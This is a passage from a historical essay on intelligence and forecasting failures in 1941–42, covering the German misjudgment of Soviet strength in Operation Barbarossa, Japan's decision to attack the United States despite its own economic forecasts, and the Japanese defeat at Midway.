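| Aircraft | 8,000 | over 15,000, many of them obsolete |

The figures for men and divisions come from Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*, which describes how the German high command reacted as the campaign went wrong. The Germans also overestimated the number of units in the western border districts by 30 to 50 per cent. This made the other errors more harmful, because the plan depended on catching most of the Red Army there.

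Some of this ignorance was hard to avoid. The Soviet Union was a secretive police state, and intercepted radio messages were the only reliable source the Germans had. Their listening stations could hear little beyond the Dnieper, so any reserves farther east were out of range. Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa* quotes a German description of the Soviet high command, according to which the marshal at its head "probably has a general staff at his disposal" but details are unknown.

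But the Germans could have learned more than they did. It was common knowledge that the Soviet Union had nearly 200 million people and conscripted its young men, so it had to have millions of trained reservists. The Soviet government boasted of its railways in German-language magazines, and a German railway journal regularly published articles about them by an expert who had lived in Minsk. When army planners asked the German state railway for information in 1940, it replied that it had none, because nobody had told it that the Soviet Union was a target.

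The generals had some reason for their low opinion of the Red Army. Stalin had dismissed, imprisoned or killed tens of thousands of its officers in 1937 and 1938, and Finland, a much smaller country, had humiliated it in the winter of 1939–40. The Germans paid less attention to the end of that war, when Soviet officers corrected their mistakes and beat the Finns.

### The first seven weeks

The attack on 22 June surprised the Soviets completely, and for two weeks it went much as planned in the north and centre. Two panzer groups, the large armoured formations that led the advance, met near Minsk before the end of June and trapped the Soviet armies west of the city. The Germans destroyed some 20 divisions there and took 290,000 prisoners and 2,500 tanks. In Ukraine the Soviets recovered faster, and their skilful counter-attacks repeatedly delayed the German tanks.

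On 3 July Halder wrote in his diary that it was "probably no overstatement" to say that Germany had won the campaign in fourteen days. He expected the army to meet only partial forces beyond the Dnieper and the Dvina. On 23 July he predicted that it would be in Moscow and Leningrad within a month and in the Caucasus oilfields by early November.

By then Army Group Centre was in difficulty at Smolensk, two-thirds of the way to Moscow. It had surrounded three more Soviet armies, but the infantry were still marching up behind the tanks, so the ring was thin. World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Smolensk in 1941* calls it "a rather leaky cauldron". Fresh Soviet armies attacked the ring from outside. German casualties on the whole front reached 179,500 by 3 August.

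On 11 August Halder admitted in his diary that the Germans had underestimated "the Russian colossus". They had expected about 200 enemy divisions but had already counted 360. The new ones were badly armed and often badly led, he wrote, but "if we smash a dozen of them, the Russians simply put up another dozen."

### Where the new divisions came from

The Soviets called up 5.3 million reservists by 1 July. These men had already done military service, so the army could form them into divisions within weeks, though it had too few officers and heavy weapons. By 1 August it had created 144 new divisions. Weapons and Warfare lists 13 new field armies sent to the front in July and another 14 in August, each about the size of a German corps. Over the summer and autumn the Soviets moved 97 existing divisions west and formed 194 new ones. German staff officers had planned to destroy an army of a known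 size and had hardly considered how fast it could grow.

At the end of July, Stalin discussed his reserves with Harry Hopkins, President Roosevelt's envoy. According to the American record published by the State Department, he claimed 240 divisions at the front and said he would have 350 under arms by the following May. He wanted as many divisions as possible to see combat, so that the men would learn that "Germans can be killed and are not supermen".

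The Soviet Union relied on railways that the Germans had dismissed as ramshackle to get millions of men to the front. Davie explains that Soviet managers ran nearly all their trains at the same slow speed, about 25 km an hour, so that no train had to wait for a faster one to pass. Even a line with primitive signals could then carry heavy traffic. The railwaymen also took their engines with them when they retreated. They lost about 40 per cent of their track in 1941 but only 15 per cent of their locomotives, so they could put more engines on the lines they still had. They wrecked the engine sheds and water supplies they left behind, and each wrecked depot crippled about 100 km of track for the Germans.

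The same trains carried the factories away. Two days after the invasion, the Soviet government set up a council to organise the evacuation. Workers unbolted the machines, loaded them on to wagons and travelled with them to the Urals, Siberia or Central Asia, where some plants started work before they had roofs. By the official Soviet count, 1,523 large factories moved between July and November. Davie estimates that a fifth of the economy moved 1,000 km east.

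Moving the factories east disrupted production, since the machines stood idle in transit. Industrial output fell by about a quarter between 1940 and 1942, from 138.5 to 103 billion roubles at constant prices, but output in the east rose from 22.7 to 52.2 billion. Thomas had based his figure of 75 per cent on the assumption that the factories would still be in place when the Germans arrived.

### Kiev and Moscow

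In August the German command had to settle an argument it had put off since the previous winter. Halder wanted to take Moscow because he expected the Red Army to commit everything it had to defending the city. Hitler had told him in December 1940 that Moscow was not especially important, and his directive for the invasion put Leningrad first. Halder did not press the point. Kamenir describes him as paying lip service to Hitler's plans while favouring a rapid push to Moscow.

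Leningrad held out, partly because the tanks approaching it had to wait for supplies. The railway line behind them could carry one train a day, according to Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR's railway system*. On 25 August Hitler sent part of Army Group Centre south into Ukraine, against Halder's wishes. Within a month these troops had helped to encircle Kiev, where the Germans captured more than 600,000 men. After the war the generals called this diversion the mistake that lost the campaign, but on 5 October 1941 Wagner wrote that he was "constantly astounded at the Führer's military judgment".

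The attack on Moscow had begun a few days earlier. It trapped another 685,000 men and opened a 480 km gap in the Soviet line. But the Germans then spread out instead of concentrating on the city, and in mid-October rain turned the roads to mud. The General Staff had warned about this yearly mud in a survey of October 1940. Some 440,000 Soviet civilians dug defences in front of the city.

By early November the average German infantry division was at 65 per cent of its full strength and the average armoured division at 35 per cent. Before meeting the armies' chiefs of staff at Orsha on 13 November, Halder sent them a map on which even the minimum line of advance ran at least 250 km beyond Moscow. They objected, and he gave up most of the plan but insisted on taking the city. When Army Group Centre's supply chief explained how few supplies he could bring forward, Halder clapped him on the back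 and told him that war took a little luck too.

The offensive stalled at the edge of Moscow in the first days of December. Winter clothing was still in depots in Poland because the army had used its trains for fuel and ammunition. In the last four weeks of the year, an average of 47.5 trains a day crossed the border to supply the whole front, instead of the planned 72. German intelligence believed that the Soviets were exhausted too, but they had more than 4 million men in the west, including divisions from Siberia that Stalin had released after learning that Japan did not intend to attack him. Their counter-offensive drove the Germans back but did not destroy them, partly because Stalin spread it along the entire front.

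As the high command revised its forecasts, it also changed its account of what it had originally expected. In September Hitler approved a strategy paper in which the high command said it had "always calculated" on the possibility that the campaign would not defeat the Soviet Union in 1941. In November Halder told his staff that they had naturally known from the start that they could not destroy the enemy completely within the year.

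### Racial ideology and planned starvation

On 27 March 1941 Walther von Brauchitsch, the army's commander-in-chief, told Germany's senior commanders that "this struggle is being waged by one race against another". Three days later Hitler told them that the war against the Soviet Union would be one of extermination, and Megargee finds no hint in any source from the time that they resisted. Most of the generals saw the Soviet Union as a deadly threat, but also as a mob of inferior Slavs under Jewish leaders that one good blow would scatter.

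The planned starvation of civilians came partly from the supply problem. The army knew it could not bring enough food forward, and the Food Ministry wanted Soviet grain for German families, whose hunger in the First World War had sapped morale. Taking Soviet food would solve both problems. Officials who met on 2 May 1941 recorded that many millions of people would starve as a result. On 8 July Halder noted Hitler's intention to dispose of the people of Moscow and Leningrad, "which otherwise we shall have to feed during the winter", as History.com's *German general's diary reveals Hitler's plans for Russia* (2009) reports. About two million Soviet prisoners of war had died by February 1942, most from hunger, cold and disease.

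These aims undermined the plan's main assumption. The Department of the Army's study opens with Clausewitz's view that only Russia's own weakness and "internal dissension" could bring the country down. There was plenty of dissension in 1941, and in some places people welcomed the Germans as liberators from Stalin. In July 1940 Hitler's aims had included an independent Ukraine, and Marcks had wanted to hand conquered areas to local non-communist governments. By the time of the invasion the Germans were offering no serious self-government to anyone, and Soviet citizens soon had good reason to think that defeat would be worse than Stalin. Kinder treatment might still have failed to bring down the regime, and it would have meant leaving the inhabitants much of the food and land that Hitler was fighting for.

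### The same forecast in London and Washington

Megargee thinks racism appears to be the only explanation for the German belief that the Soviet regime would collapse. But people who did not share Nazi ideology made very similar forecasts. Churchill said over dinner on 21 June that Russia would certainly lose. The historian Ian Kershaw, interviewed for *Early Nazi success*, says American intelligence expected the Red Army to last three to six weeks, less than the five months Hitler allowed. *War of the Dinosaurs*, an article on the invasion in the American magazine Time, said Germany might conquer Russia "with ease".

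Martin Kahn's *The Western Allies and Soviet Potential in World War II* examines why British and American officials were so wrong about Soviet strength. Like the Germans, they had seen Stalin's purges and the Red Army's defeats in Finland, and they had just watched the German army beat France. They also doubted that the Soviets could run their economy competently, and badly underrated how many men and weapons the country could muster. A sensible observer in June 1941 could therefore have expected a German victory without believing in inferior races. But the agreement between German and Western observers is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they all relied on much the same few facts, and many of them had their own prejudices about Russians and communists.

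The forecasts also differed. On 11 July, in *Strategic Estimate of the Situation*, Brigadier General Sherman Miles, the acting head of US Army intelligence, wrote that he expected the Soviet Union at most to "remain in being in her distant fastnesses" once the German attack was spent. He was still much too pessimistic, but he allowed for the outcome that Marcks had mentioned and Halder had ignored, in which the Soviet government lost European Russia but did not make peace. An American who misjudged the Red Army also risked much less than a German general who sent 3 million men against it with supplies for one short campaign.

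Ideology explains the later mistakes better than the first one. By November, Halder had counted the new Soviet divisions and read the supply reports, yet he still set an objective 250 km beyond Moscow. Nothing known about the war in Finland or the purges could justify that objective.

### Whether Germany could have won

The American historian Russel Stolfi argues that Germany could have won by driving straight on to Moscow in August. *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, a discussion on the Axis History Forum, quotes his argument. He says railway troops had extended the converted line to Smolensk before the end of July, and thinks this could have supported an offensive towards Moscow before the middle of August. Casualties need not have stopped the offensive, since the army had expected to lose 275,000 men by the end of August, and by 3 August its losses were running only about a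 tenth above the expected rate.

Davie's evidence on the railways counts against his argument. German maps show trains unloading at Orsha, more than 100 km short of Smolensk, on 31 July, and standard-gauge trains unloading at Smolensk only on 28 August. Enough track had the right gauge, but the army had not repaired the signals, telephones and engine sheds. The transport officer of Army Group Centre also did not realize until August that he could run 24 trains a day only if they were unloaded on arrival. Moscow was about 400 km beyond Smolensk. At that distance, according to the table above, the lorries still running could deliver about half of what the troops needed. A smaller force with good stocks might have reached Moscow, but it would have had to fight a much larger enemy there.

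David Glantz, an American historian of the Red Army, regards the pause as unavoidable. In *Barbarossa Derailed* he writes that Army Group Centre had to halt for about two weeks to defeat the armies it had encircled at Smolensk, and could not advance on Moscow until it had beaten the Soviet forces on its flanks. The troops later captured at Kiev would have been south of any German column that went straight for the capital. Stolfi has to assume that they would have stayed there, or that the fall of Moscow would have made them irrelevant.

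David Stahel goes further in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East* (2009), arguing that the invasion had already failed by the end of August because the panzer groups were worn out and Germany had no other way to end the war quickly. In his view, the victories at Kiev and in October hid this failure but did not reverse it. He is right that the plan for a short campaign had failed by the end of August. It is less certain that the Soviets were safe, since in October they had almost no forces between the Germans and Moscow, and much of the government left the city.

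Moscow was more valuable than it had been in 1812, when Napoleon took it and still lost. It was the hub of the railway network and one of four main industrial regions, and the Soviets had already lost the use of two others, Leningrad and the Donets Basin. Its fall might have broken Stalin's government. If the government had survived, the Germans would have had to hold the city through the winter at the far end of their supply system, and at least 70 per cent of their locomotives had stopped working by February.

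## Why Japan chose war in 1941 against its own forecasts

Japan's leaders attacked the United States on 7 December 1941, days after the German advance stalled outside Moscow. Their own economists and officers had warned them that Japan could not win a long war, and they expected this one to be long. They attacked anyway because they thought the alternatives were worse. The German generals who planned the invasion of the Soviet Union, by contrast, had expected to win within months.

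### Oil and the embargo

Japan's invasion of China in 1937 had grown into a full-scale war that its generals had neither expected nor wanted. By 1941 about 180,000 Japanese had died there, and the army could not win but was unwilling to withdraw. The fighting also used up oil. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, with at least three-quarters of the imports coming from the United States. The only other convenient supplier big enough was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

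The United States opposed Japan's war in China and began restricting exports to Japan in 1940, starting with aviation fuel and some scrap metal. On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders decided to occupy southern French Indochina, from which they could strike at British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. They resolved that Japan "will not be deterred by the possibility of being involved in a war" with Britain and the United States. On 26 July, the day after the troops moved in, Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, so Japan could no longer spend its dollars without American permission.

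Roosevelt seems to have wanted something milder than an embargo. He called the order a noose that he would jerk now and then, and he expected some oil to keep flowing. But officials in the State Department and the Treasury, among them Dean Acheson, turned down every Japanese application. Acheson assumed that "no rational Japanese" would respond by attacking the United States. Roosevelt learned of the refusals in August and let them stand, for reasons that remain unclear.

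The severity of the American response surprised the Japanese, who hurriedly reviewed their oil stocks. Their estimates of how long the oil would last varied with how much they assumed the country would use. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the Emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the Planning Board, which coordinated the war economy, said on 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. In November General Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, spoke of two years. On any of these estimates, the longer Japan waited, the less fuel it would have for a war.

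### The forecasts

The army itself had commissioned the most detailed study. After Soviet troops beat the Japanese at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border, in 1939, the War Ministry set up a research unit under Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru to find weak points in the economies of likely enemies and estimate how long Japan's own could hold out. Akimaru recruited well-known economists, including Hiromi Arisawa, who was on bail on a political charge. According to Kuniaki Makino's *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論* ("Conclusions of the Army Akimaru Unit's Economic Research"), the group studying Japan reported around the start of 1941 that the country could not fight a war twice the size of the one in China.

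The economists assumed a war of a certain size and checked whether Britain and the United States each had the output, workers and ships to support it. They finished in July 1941.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed forces | 4 million men | 2.5 million men |
| Assumed cost | £4 billion | $20 billion |
| Result | $5.75 billion short of military supplies | needs only 60% of the labour it can mobilise, and has $13.8 billion of supplies to spare after 12 to 18 months |

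Together, Britain and the United States could cover Britain's shortage and still have about $8 billion of supplies left for other allies. The economists found one serious weakness, the shipping that carried American goods to Britain. They calculated that the two countries could build little more than 6 million tons of ships a year, so sinking over 500,000 tons a month would make American aid useless.

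Makino's *『英米合作経済抗戦力調査』（陸軍秋丸機関報告書）* ("The Akimaru Unit's Survey of Anglo-American Economic War Potential") traces the economists' shipbuilding figure of 6 million tons to the sum of two record outputs, America's 4.08 million tons in 1919 and Britain's 2.06 million in 1920. The economists did not allow for welding and prefabrication, and in 1943 the United States alone built 12.5 million tons. Holtzendorff's 1916 submarine forecast had also assumed that the enemy would not adapt.

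Even on the economists' figures, only Germany could sink enough ships in the Atlantic. A companion study predicted that German economic strength would peak in 1941 and then decline. Germany could sustain a long war only if it beat the Soviet Union in about two months and could quickly use Soviet labour and food. The study still recommended that Japan advance south to seize resources.

Makino shows that Arisawa was wrong to say after the war that the army had burned the report on Britain and America because it was unwelcome. He found one volume for sale on a second-hand book website in 2014, and army papers from 1942 refer to the report as already distributed. He thinks the army saw no need to suppress it because little in it was new. The press was already reporting heavy British losses to German submarines, and the economist who wrote the companion study published his findings on Germany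 in magazines. Makino also considers the unit's reports so ambiguous that readers could interpret them however they liked. One of Akimaru's superiors recalled that the economists had gone along with the mood in the army by adding that even such a strong economy might be broken.

Colonel Kikusaburo Okada, who ran the War Ministry's war supplies section, reached similar conclusions. In January 1941 he judged that Japan could seize the south in a war of less than two years if the Soviet Union stayed out, but that a long war would be very dangerous. In March he forecast that Japan's material strength would fall to 75–80 per cent of its existing level in the first year of war and to 65–70 per cent in the second. Even if shipyards replaced every lost ship, he remained worried about the economy of the conquered areas. Tojo had him repeat the assessment after the embargo, and Okada still could not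 vouch for anything beyond two years.

The Total War Research Institute, a government body under the Planning Board, simulated the war and concluded in late August that Japan would lose any war with the United States. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026) recounts this finding and adds that the War Ministry and army intelligence made similar estimates. Yet Morton describes other studies by the same institute that proposed invading the Dutch East Indies in November and making surprise attacks on British and American territory in December. These studies helped the army and navy agree on a strategy by mid-August.

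Late in 1941 Japan's navy had 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage. From the two countries' building programmes, its planners expected this to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Combined Fleet, had served in the United States and seen its factories. In 1940 he told the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. According to *How Japan went to war* (Richardson, 2015), he warned the naval staff in September 1941 that a war "with so little chance of success should not be fought". But he had been planning the attack on Pearl Harbor since January, and he offered to resign when the staff called it too risky. He argued that if Japan advanced south, it had to destroy the American fleet first.

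### The conferences from September to December

The prime minister, the main ministers and the service chiefs debated policy at Liaison Conferences. They then took important decisions to an Imperial Conference, where the Emperor normally listened in silence and approved them, though he asked questions in private. Saito (2014), in *リアリズムとリベラリズムの相克* ("The Conflict between Realism and Liberalism"), quotes an admiral's diary on an audience at the end of July, when the Emperor asked Nagano about a long war. Nagano had promised victory in his paper, but he admitted that he could not count on it.

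The Imperial Conference of 6 September decided to continue negotiating while completing preparations for war by the end of October. If there was no reasonable hope of agreement by early October, Japan would decide to fight. Konoe did not regard this as a decision for war, but Tojo, then war minister, did. Nagano told a conference that month that "Japan would rather go down fighting than ignobly surrender without a struggle". According to a briefing paper, if Japan made concessions, the Americans would grow stronger and demand more, until Japan had to "lie prostrate" at their feet.

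On 12 October Konoe invited the war, navy and foreign ministers and Suzuki to his home. According to the Japanese archive JACAR, Konoe and the foreign minister suggested withdrawing troops from China, but Tojo strongly opposed it. The navy minister would not commit himself, although many of the doubts about the war came from his own service. Konoe resigned four days later.

Tojo succeeded him, with instructions from the Emperor to reconsider the whole question without regard to the decision of 6 September. He and his colleagues met almost continuously for more than two weeks. On 5 November they reached much the same decision as before, with a new deadline at the end of the month. Tojo feared that Japan would be a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. Suzuki argued that Japan would probably win the opening campaigns and would be better off using the gains to build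 up its strength than waiting for its enemies to act.

Japan then offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States supplied oil and stopped interfering in China. The American naval chief and the army's head of war planning wanted a temporary agreement to gain time for preparations in the Philippines. Roosevelt and his secretary of state dropped the idea after China protested, and on 26 November they rejected the offer. The Pearl Harbor force sailed the same day, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded.

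At the end of November Tojo explained the decision to former prime ministers. Konoe asked why Japan could not continue "with broken economic relations but without war". Tojo replied that this would end in "gradual impoverishment". On 1 December the Imperial Conference voted unanimously for war.

### How the war was supposed to end

Japan planned to win a settlement from the United States without invading it. It would disable the American fleet, overrun South-East Asia, and then fortify a perimeter running from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, through Wake and the Marshall Islands to Java, Sumatra and Burma. The planners expected the Americans to be unable to attack for eighteen months to two years. By then Japan would be drawing oil, rubber and bauxite (the ore for aluminium) from inside the perimeter, and the Americans would have to fight for one island after another. Eventually they would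 tire and accept terms that left Japan with most of its gains.

Japan needed raw materials. Wada's *Japanese Perspective of Total War* puts its self-sufficiency at 7 per cent for oil and iron ore and zero for bauxite and rubber, and its steel output at a tenth of America's. Wada also describes the plan for ending the war that Japan's leaders adopted on 15 November. Japan would defeat China and help Germany and Italy defeat Britain, so that the United States would lose the will to continue. "If Britain is defeated," Nagano said, "Americans will have to do some thinking." But after four years of fighting, Japan still had no sure way of beating China, and it had not coordinated anything with the Germans.

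The other assumption was that Americans would not endure a long war. Rear Admiral Tasuku Nakazawa called the United States "a composite nation of immigrants" that lacked unity and would give up after one severe blow. Yamamoto disagreed and argued that Japan could not keep such a war limited. He wrote that taking Hawaii and San Francisco would not be enough, and that Japan would have to "march into Washington and sign the treaty in the White House".

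### Was it a rational gamble?

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, thinks the decision was rational. Japan's leaders debated at length and chose between two outcomes they hated. Their strength relative to America's was falling fast, and they did not trust the Americans to stop at one set of demands, as in the commitment-problem model. The timing also made sense. Morton notes that by March 1942 American reinforcements would have made the plan extremely hazardous, and that Japan wanted to finish in Malaya by spring in case the Soviet Union attacked in Manchuria.

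Japan's decline explains the timing of its attack better than its decision to go to war. A declining power gains by attacking early only if the war is not too destructive, and Japan's leaders had forecasts of a long war that would exhaust the country. They had also caused much of the decline themselves. The embargo was a response to the occupation of southern Indochina, which they had ordered knowing it might lead to war.

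### Gambling to avoid a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers a different explanation. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, often what they have now, and doubling a loss makes it feel less than twice as bad. People facing a certain loss will therefore often gamble to avoid it, even if the gamble loses more on average.

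Suppose Japan would certainly lose 60 units by giving in to the American demands, while war offers a 30 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 70 per cent chance of losing 100. The average loss from war is 70, so a leader who compared the averages would give in. But if the pain of a loss grows with its square root, giving in causes pain of √60, or about 7.7, while war causes an average of 0.7 × √100, or 7.0, so the leader prefers war.

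If he had already accepted losing the 60, he would see the same war as a 30 per cent chance of winning back the 60 and a 70 per cent chance of losing another 40.

| Reference point | Giving in | War | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empire as it is | −7.7 | −7.0 | war |
| The empire after giving in | 0 | −2.1 | peace |

In *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, Levi and Whyte (1997) coded the transcripts of the 1941 deliberations and found results consistent with the theory. *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (Kobayashi, 2025) applies the theory to the army, emphasising desires and emotions. The leaders treated the existing empire as their reference point. Tojo said he could not bear to abandon China after 200,000 men had died there, and the president of the Privy Council, Yoshimichi Hara, said that giving in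 would throw away the gains of Japan's earlier wars against China and Russia. Makino's research helps explain why war looked like a gamble rather than a certain defeat. The army's economists saw no hope in a long war, but they left open the possibility that a quick German victory over the Soviet Union would bring down Britain.

Nobody knows how great a loss the leaders expected from giving in. If they put it at 80 instead of 60, war was the better choice on average loss alone, and they could have chosen it without any bias. They had some reason to expect a large loss, because they feared that the Americans would demand Manchuria next, and perhaps Korea.

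### What the leaders avoided discussing

In *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, Moriyama objects to the stereotype that the Japanese are "information illiterate". The forecasts support him, since the leaders had most of the facts they needed, though they were much worse at discussing them. Record finds that they never openly faced the possibility of defeat or its consequences at the Liaison Conferences. The army made no assessment of the United States as an enemy because it considered that war the navy's business. It would go along unless the navy said plainly that Japan could not win, which the navy never did. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of a book by the historian Eri Hotta, reports Hotta's view that the complicated decision-making process left nobody feeling responsible for the war.

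The clearest example is the forecast about Germany. In July the Japanese army's economists had said that Germany needed to beat the Soviet Union in about two months. Japan's plan of 15 November still relied on Germany to help defeat Britain. By 1 December the Soviet campaign had lasted more than five months, and the Red Army was still fighting. A leader who had knowingly accepted a desperate gamble would have checked whether the one condition that gave it hope of success still held. The forecasts of shortage, by contrast, affected every discussion because they supported acting quickly.

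### Leaving American territory alone

Record and Morton argue that Japan could have seized the British and Dutch colonies without attacking the Philippines or Hawaii. Roosevelt would then have had to ask Congress to go to war for European colonies. In a Gallup poll of February 1941, 56 per cent of Americans favoured an effort to keep Japan out of the Dutch East Indies and Singapore, but only 39 per cent would risk war to do so. In August the House of Representatives extended conscription by a single vote. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins recalled that the president had worried for months that Japan would avoid attacking American territory.

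In August, army planners proposed taking Malaya first and bypassing the Philippines, in the hope of delaying American entry into the war. The navy replied that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines would then lie across the route between Japan and the oil it planned to seize. It also insisted that the United States would fight if Japan attacked Britain. Roosevelt assured the British ambassador of this a few days before Pearl Harbor, although only Congress could declare war.

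The navy was right about the military danger. If the United States had entered the war six months later, it would have had an undamaged fleet and stronger forces in the Philippines. But Japan's plan for ending the war depended on Americans tiring of it. Morton, quoted in Record's later Strategic Studies Institute monograph, thinks that even if the United States had gone to war over the European colonies, Americans would have been more willing to accept a negotiated peace. The attack on Pearl Harbor protected the opening campaign for about six months but made such a peace much harder.

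## Japan's overextension and the defeat at Midway in 1942

The attack on Pearl Harbor gave Japan time to complete its opening campaign, which went faster than its planners had expected. By the spring of 1942 the navy had a large and almost undamaged fleet but no agreed plan for using it. On 4 June it lost four aircraft carriers off Midway, an American atoll about 1,300 miles north-west of Hawaii.

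### Five months of victories

Japan lost only 29 aircraft at Pearl Harbor. Three days later its bombers sank two British capital ships off Malaya. Hong Kong fell on 25 December 1941, Manila on 2 January 1942 and Singapore on 15 February. Rangoon and the Dutch East Indies followed in early March, though the last American fortress in the Philippines held out until 6 May. In these months, according to Weapons and Warfare, Japan lost 23 warships, none larger than a destroyer. It also lost 300,000 tons of merchant shipping, but captured more than that in Allied harbours.

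These victories were weaker evidence of Japanese strength than they seemed. Most of the defenders were colonial garrisons that could expect little help from Europe, and the American fleet at Pearl Harbor had been attacked in port during peacetime. Japan's main carrier force, under Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, met only one enemy carrier before May, the British *Hermes*, which it sank off Ceylon in April when the ship had no aircraft aboard.

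### The argument over what to do next

Shindo points out in *From Opportunity to Strategic Necessity* that before the war the navy had made no concrete plans to go south beyond Rabaul, near New Guinea. Yashiro's *Japanese Strategy in the Second Phase of the Pacific War* describes the argument that followed. The army wanted to stop, cut its forces in the south from about 450,000 men to 250,000, and turn back to China and the Soviet border. The navy wanted to keep attacking. On 7 March a Liaison Conference agreed that Japan would prepare for a long war and also take "active measures" if an opportunity arose. This satisfied both services because each could read the text as supporting its own policy.

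There were several directions in which Japan could attack:

- **Australia.** Some naval officers wanted to invade, but the army thought this was beyond the limit of Japan's advance. It agreed instead to take Fiji, Samoa and New Caledonia, which would cut the route from the United States to Australia and needed few soldiers.
- **The Indian Ocean.** An offensive there would hurt Britain and might help Germany and Italy, on whom Japan's plan for ending the war depended.
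- **Hawaii.** The army rejected an invasion, but Admiral Yamamoto wanted to seize Midway. He expected the American carriers, which had been away from Pearl Harbor on the day of the attack, to come out and fight for it.

The Naval General Staff objected that Japan could not supply or defend isolated bases so far east, but Yamamoto's staff wore down its resistance. *The Battles for Midway and the Aleutians*, part of a history of American naval codebreaking, dates the General Staff's reluctant approval to 16 April, on condition that Fiji and Samoa came first. Two days later, American bombers led by James Doolittle from the carrier *Hornet* raided Tokyo and other cities. They did little damage, but they exposed the gap in Japan's defences that Yamamoto wanted to close. By the end of April, Midway had moved ahead of Fiji and Samoa, and the army, which had meant to stay out, was contributing troops.

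The army had in effect been arguing that Japan was near its culminating point. Yashiro notes that neither service ever clearly defined where that point was.

### The plan and the missing carriers

The order of 5 May gave the fleet two aims, to capture Midway as a patrol base and to destroy the American ships that came to defend it. The Demobilization Bureau's *Japanese Monograph No. 93*, which former Japanese officers wrote after the war, partly from memory, sets out the plan. Nagumo had to bomb the island before the landing and be ready to fight a fleet. The two tasks needed different weapons, and his ships could not easily move away from a threat while they had to stay near the island and keep to the invasion timetable.

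Yamamoto committed more than 200 ships, including eight carriers, but spread them across the North Pacific:

| Force | Carriers | Planned position |
|---|---|---|
| Nagumo's striking force | 4 | 250 miles north-west of Midway |
| Yamamoto's battleships | 1 small | 600 miles north-west of Midway |
| Main cover for the landing | 1 small | 400 miles west of Midway |
| Northern force | 2 | off the Aleutian Islands, Alaska |

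Cox (2017), the director of the US Navy's history office, explains in *Battle of Midway* that Yamamoto scattered his ships on purpose because he thought the Americans were demoralised and would refuse to fight if they saw his full strength. This left the ships too far apart to help one another, so Nagumo had 248 carrier aircraft against 233 on three American carriers and 127 more on Midway.

Two of Japan's best carriers, *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku*, were missing at Midway. Yamamoto had lent them to an attack on Port Moresby in New Guinea. This led to the Battle of the Coral Sea on 7 and 8 May, the first battle between carriers. Japan lost a small carrier there and the Americans lost the *Lexington*. *Shokaku* needed about three months of repairs, and *Zuikaku* had lost too many of its aircraft. The Japanese believed they had also sunk the *Yorktown*, but the Americans patched it up in three days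 at Pearl Harbor and sent it to Midway. *Japanese Plans*, a chapter of the US Marine Corps' history, judges that the two Japanese carriers might well have been decisive at Midway.

Yamamoto's staff tested the plan in a war game aboard his flagship, the *Yamato*, in early May. According to Cox, the officer playing the Americans did what they later did in the battle, with similar results. The umpire ruled this impossible and reversed the Japanese losses. Warrior Maven's *Why the Japanese Lost the Battle of Midway* quotes the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, who call the games "four days of scripted silliness".

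An umpire in a war game can reasonably restore a sunken ship so that the players can practise the next stage, but he should still report the loss as a weakness in the plan. Yamamoto did not change his plan. Later in May several units asked for more time because they had only just returned from other operations and had hardly studied their orders, but he refused.

### Victory disease

"Victory disease" is overconfidence that grows with repeated success until commanders neglect precautions and ignore warnings. Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor, spread the term through the book on Midway he wrote with Masatake Okumiya, another naval officer. The term's origin is less clear. The Marine Corps history describes Fuchida and Okumiya's book as valuable but says they "sometimes sound like men on the morning after".

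Evidence for the diagnosis predates the battle. The Midway operations order said that "the enemy lacks the will to fight". Yashiro writes that after Japan's least experienced carrier division held its own against the Americans at the Coral Sea, officers concluded that the better divisions would win easily, and few noticed that Japan had failed to take Port Moresby. A submarine watching Midway accurately reported that the island was on alert, but the Japanese did not change their plan in response.

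The run of victories cannot fully explain Japan's overconfidence, which survived the defeat at Midway. On 13 June the navy drafted a new plan that kept to the offensive in the Pacific with only minor changes. In late July Imperial General Headquarters did not expect a serious Allied counter-offensive before the end of 1943, but the Americans landed on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, on 7 August. The navy had concealed its losses from Tojo and the army, which partly excuses the army's planners but not the navy's. Even before the war, Admiral Nakazawa and others had believed that Americans would not fight hard.

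Yamamoto had good reason to seek a battle early in 1942, because the United States was already building eleven carriers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. But the need for an early battle did not justify dividing his fleet.

### How the Americans identified the target

American codebreakers were reading parts of JN-25, the Japanese navy's main code. Messages about the coming attack gave the target as "AF". In March analysts in the Philippines identified AF as Midway, and Joseph Rochefort's unit in Hawaii agreed. Some analysts in Washington suspected the target was Samoa, the American west coast or Hawaii.

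According to a well-known story, Rochefort's unit used a trick to confirm that AF was Midway. It sent instructions by undersea cable for Midway to radio, in plain language, that it was short of fresh water. On 22 May the codebreakers reported a Japanese message saying that AF had water for only two weeks. *The Battles for Midway and the Aleutians* prints the intercepted message but finds no direct evidence that anyone planned the trick. The historian Craig Symonds, whom Sarah Pruitt quotes on History.com, accepts the story but says Rochefort already knew that AF was Midway and wanted to convince Washington.

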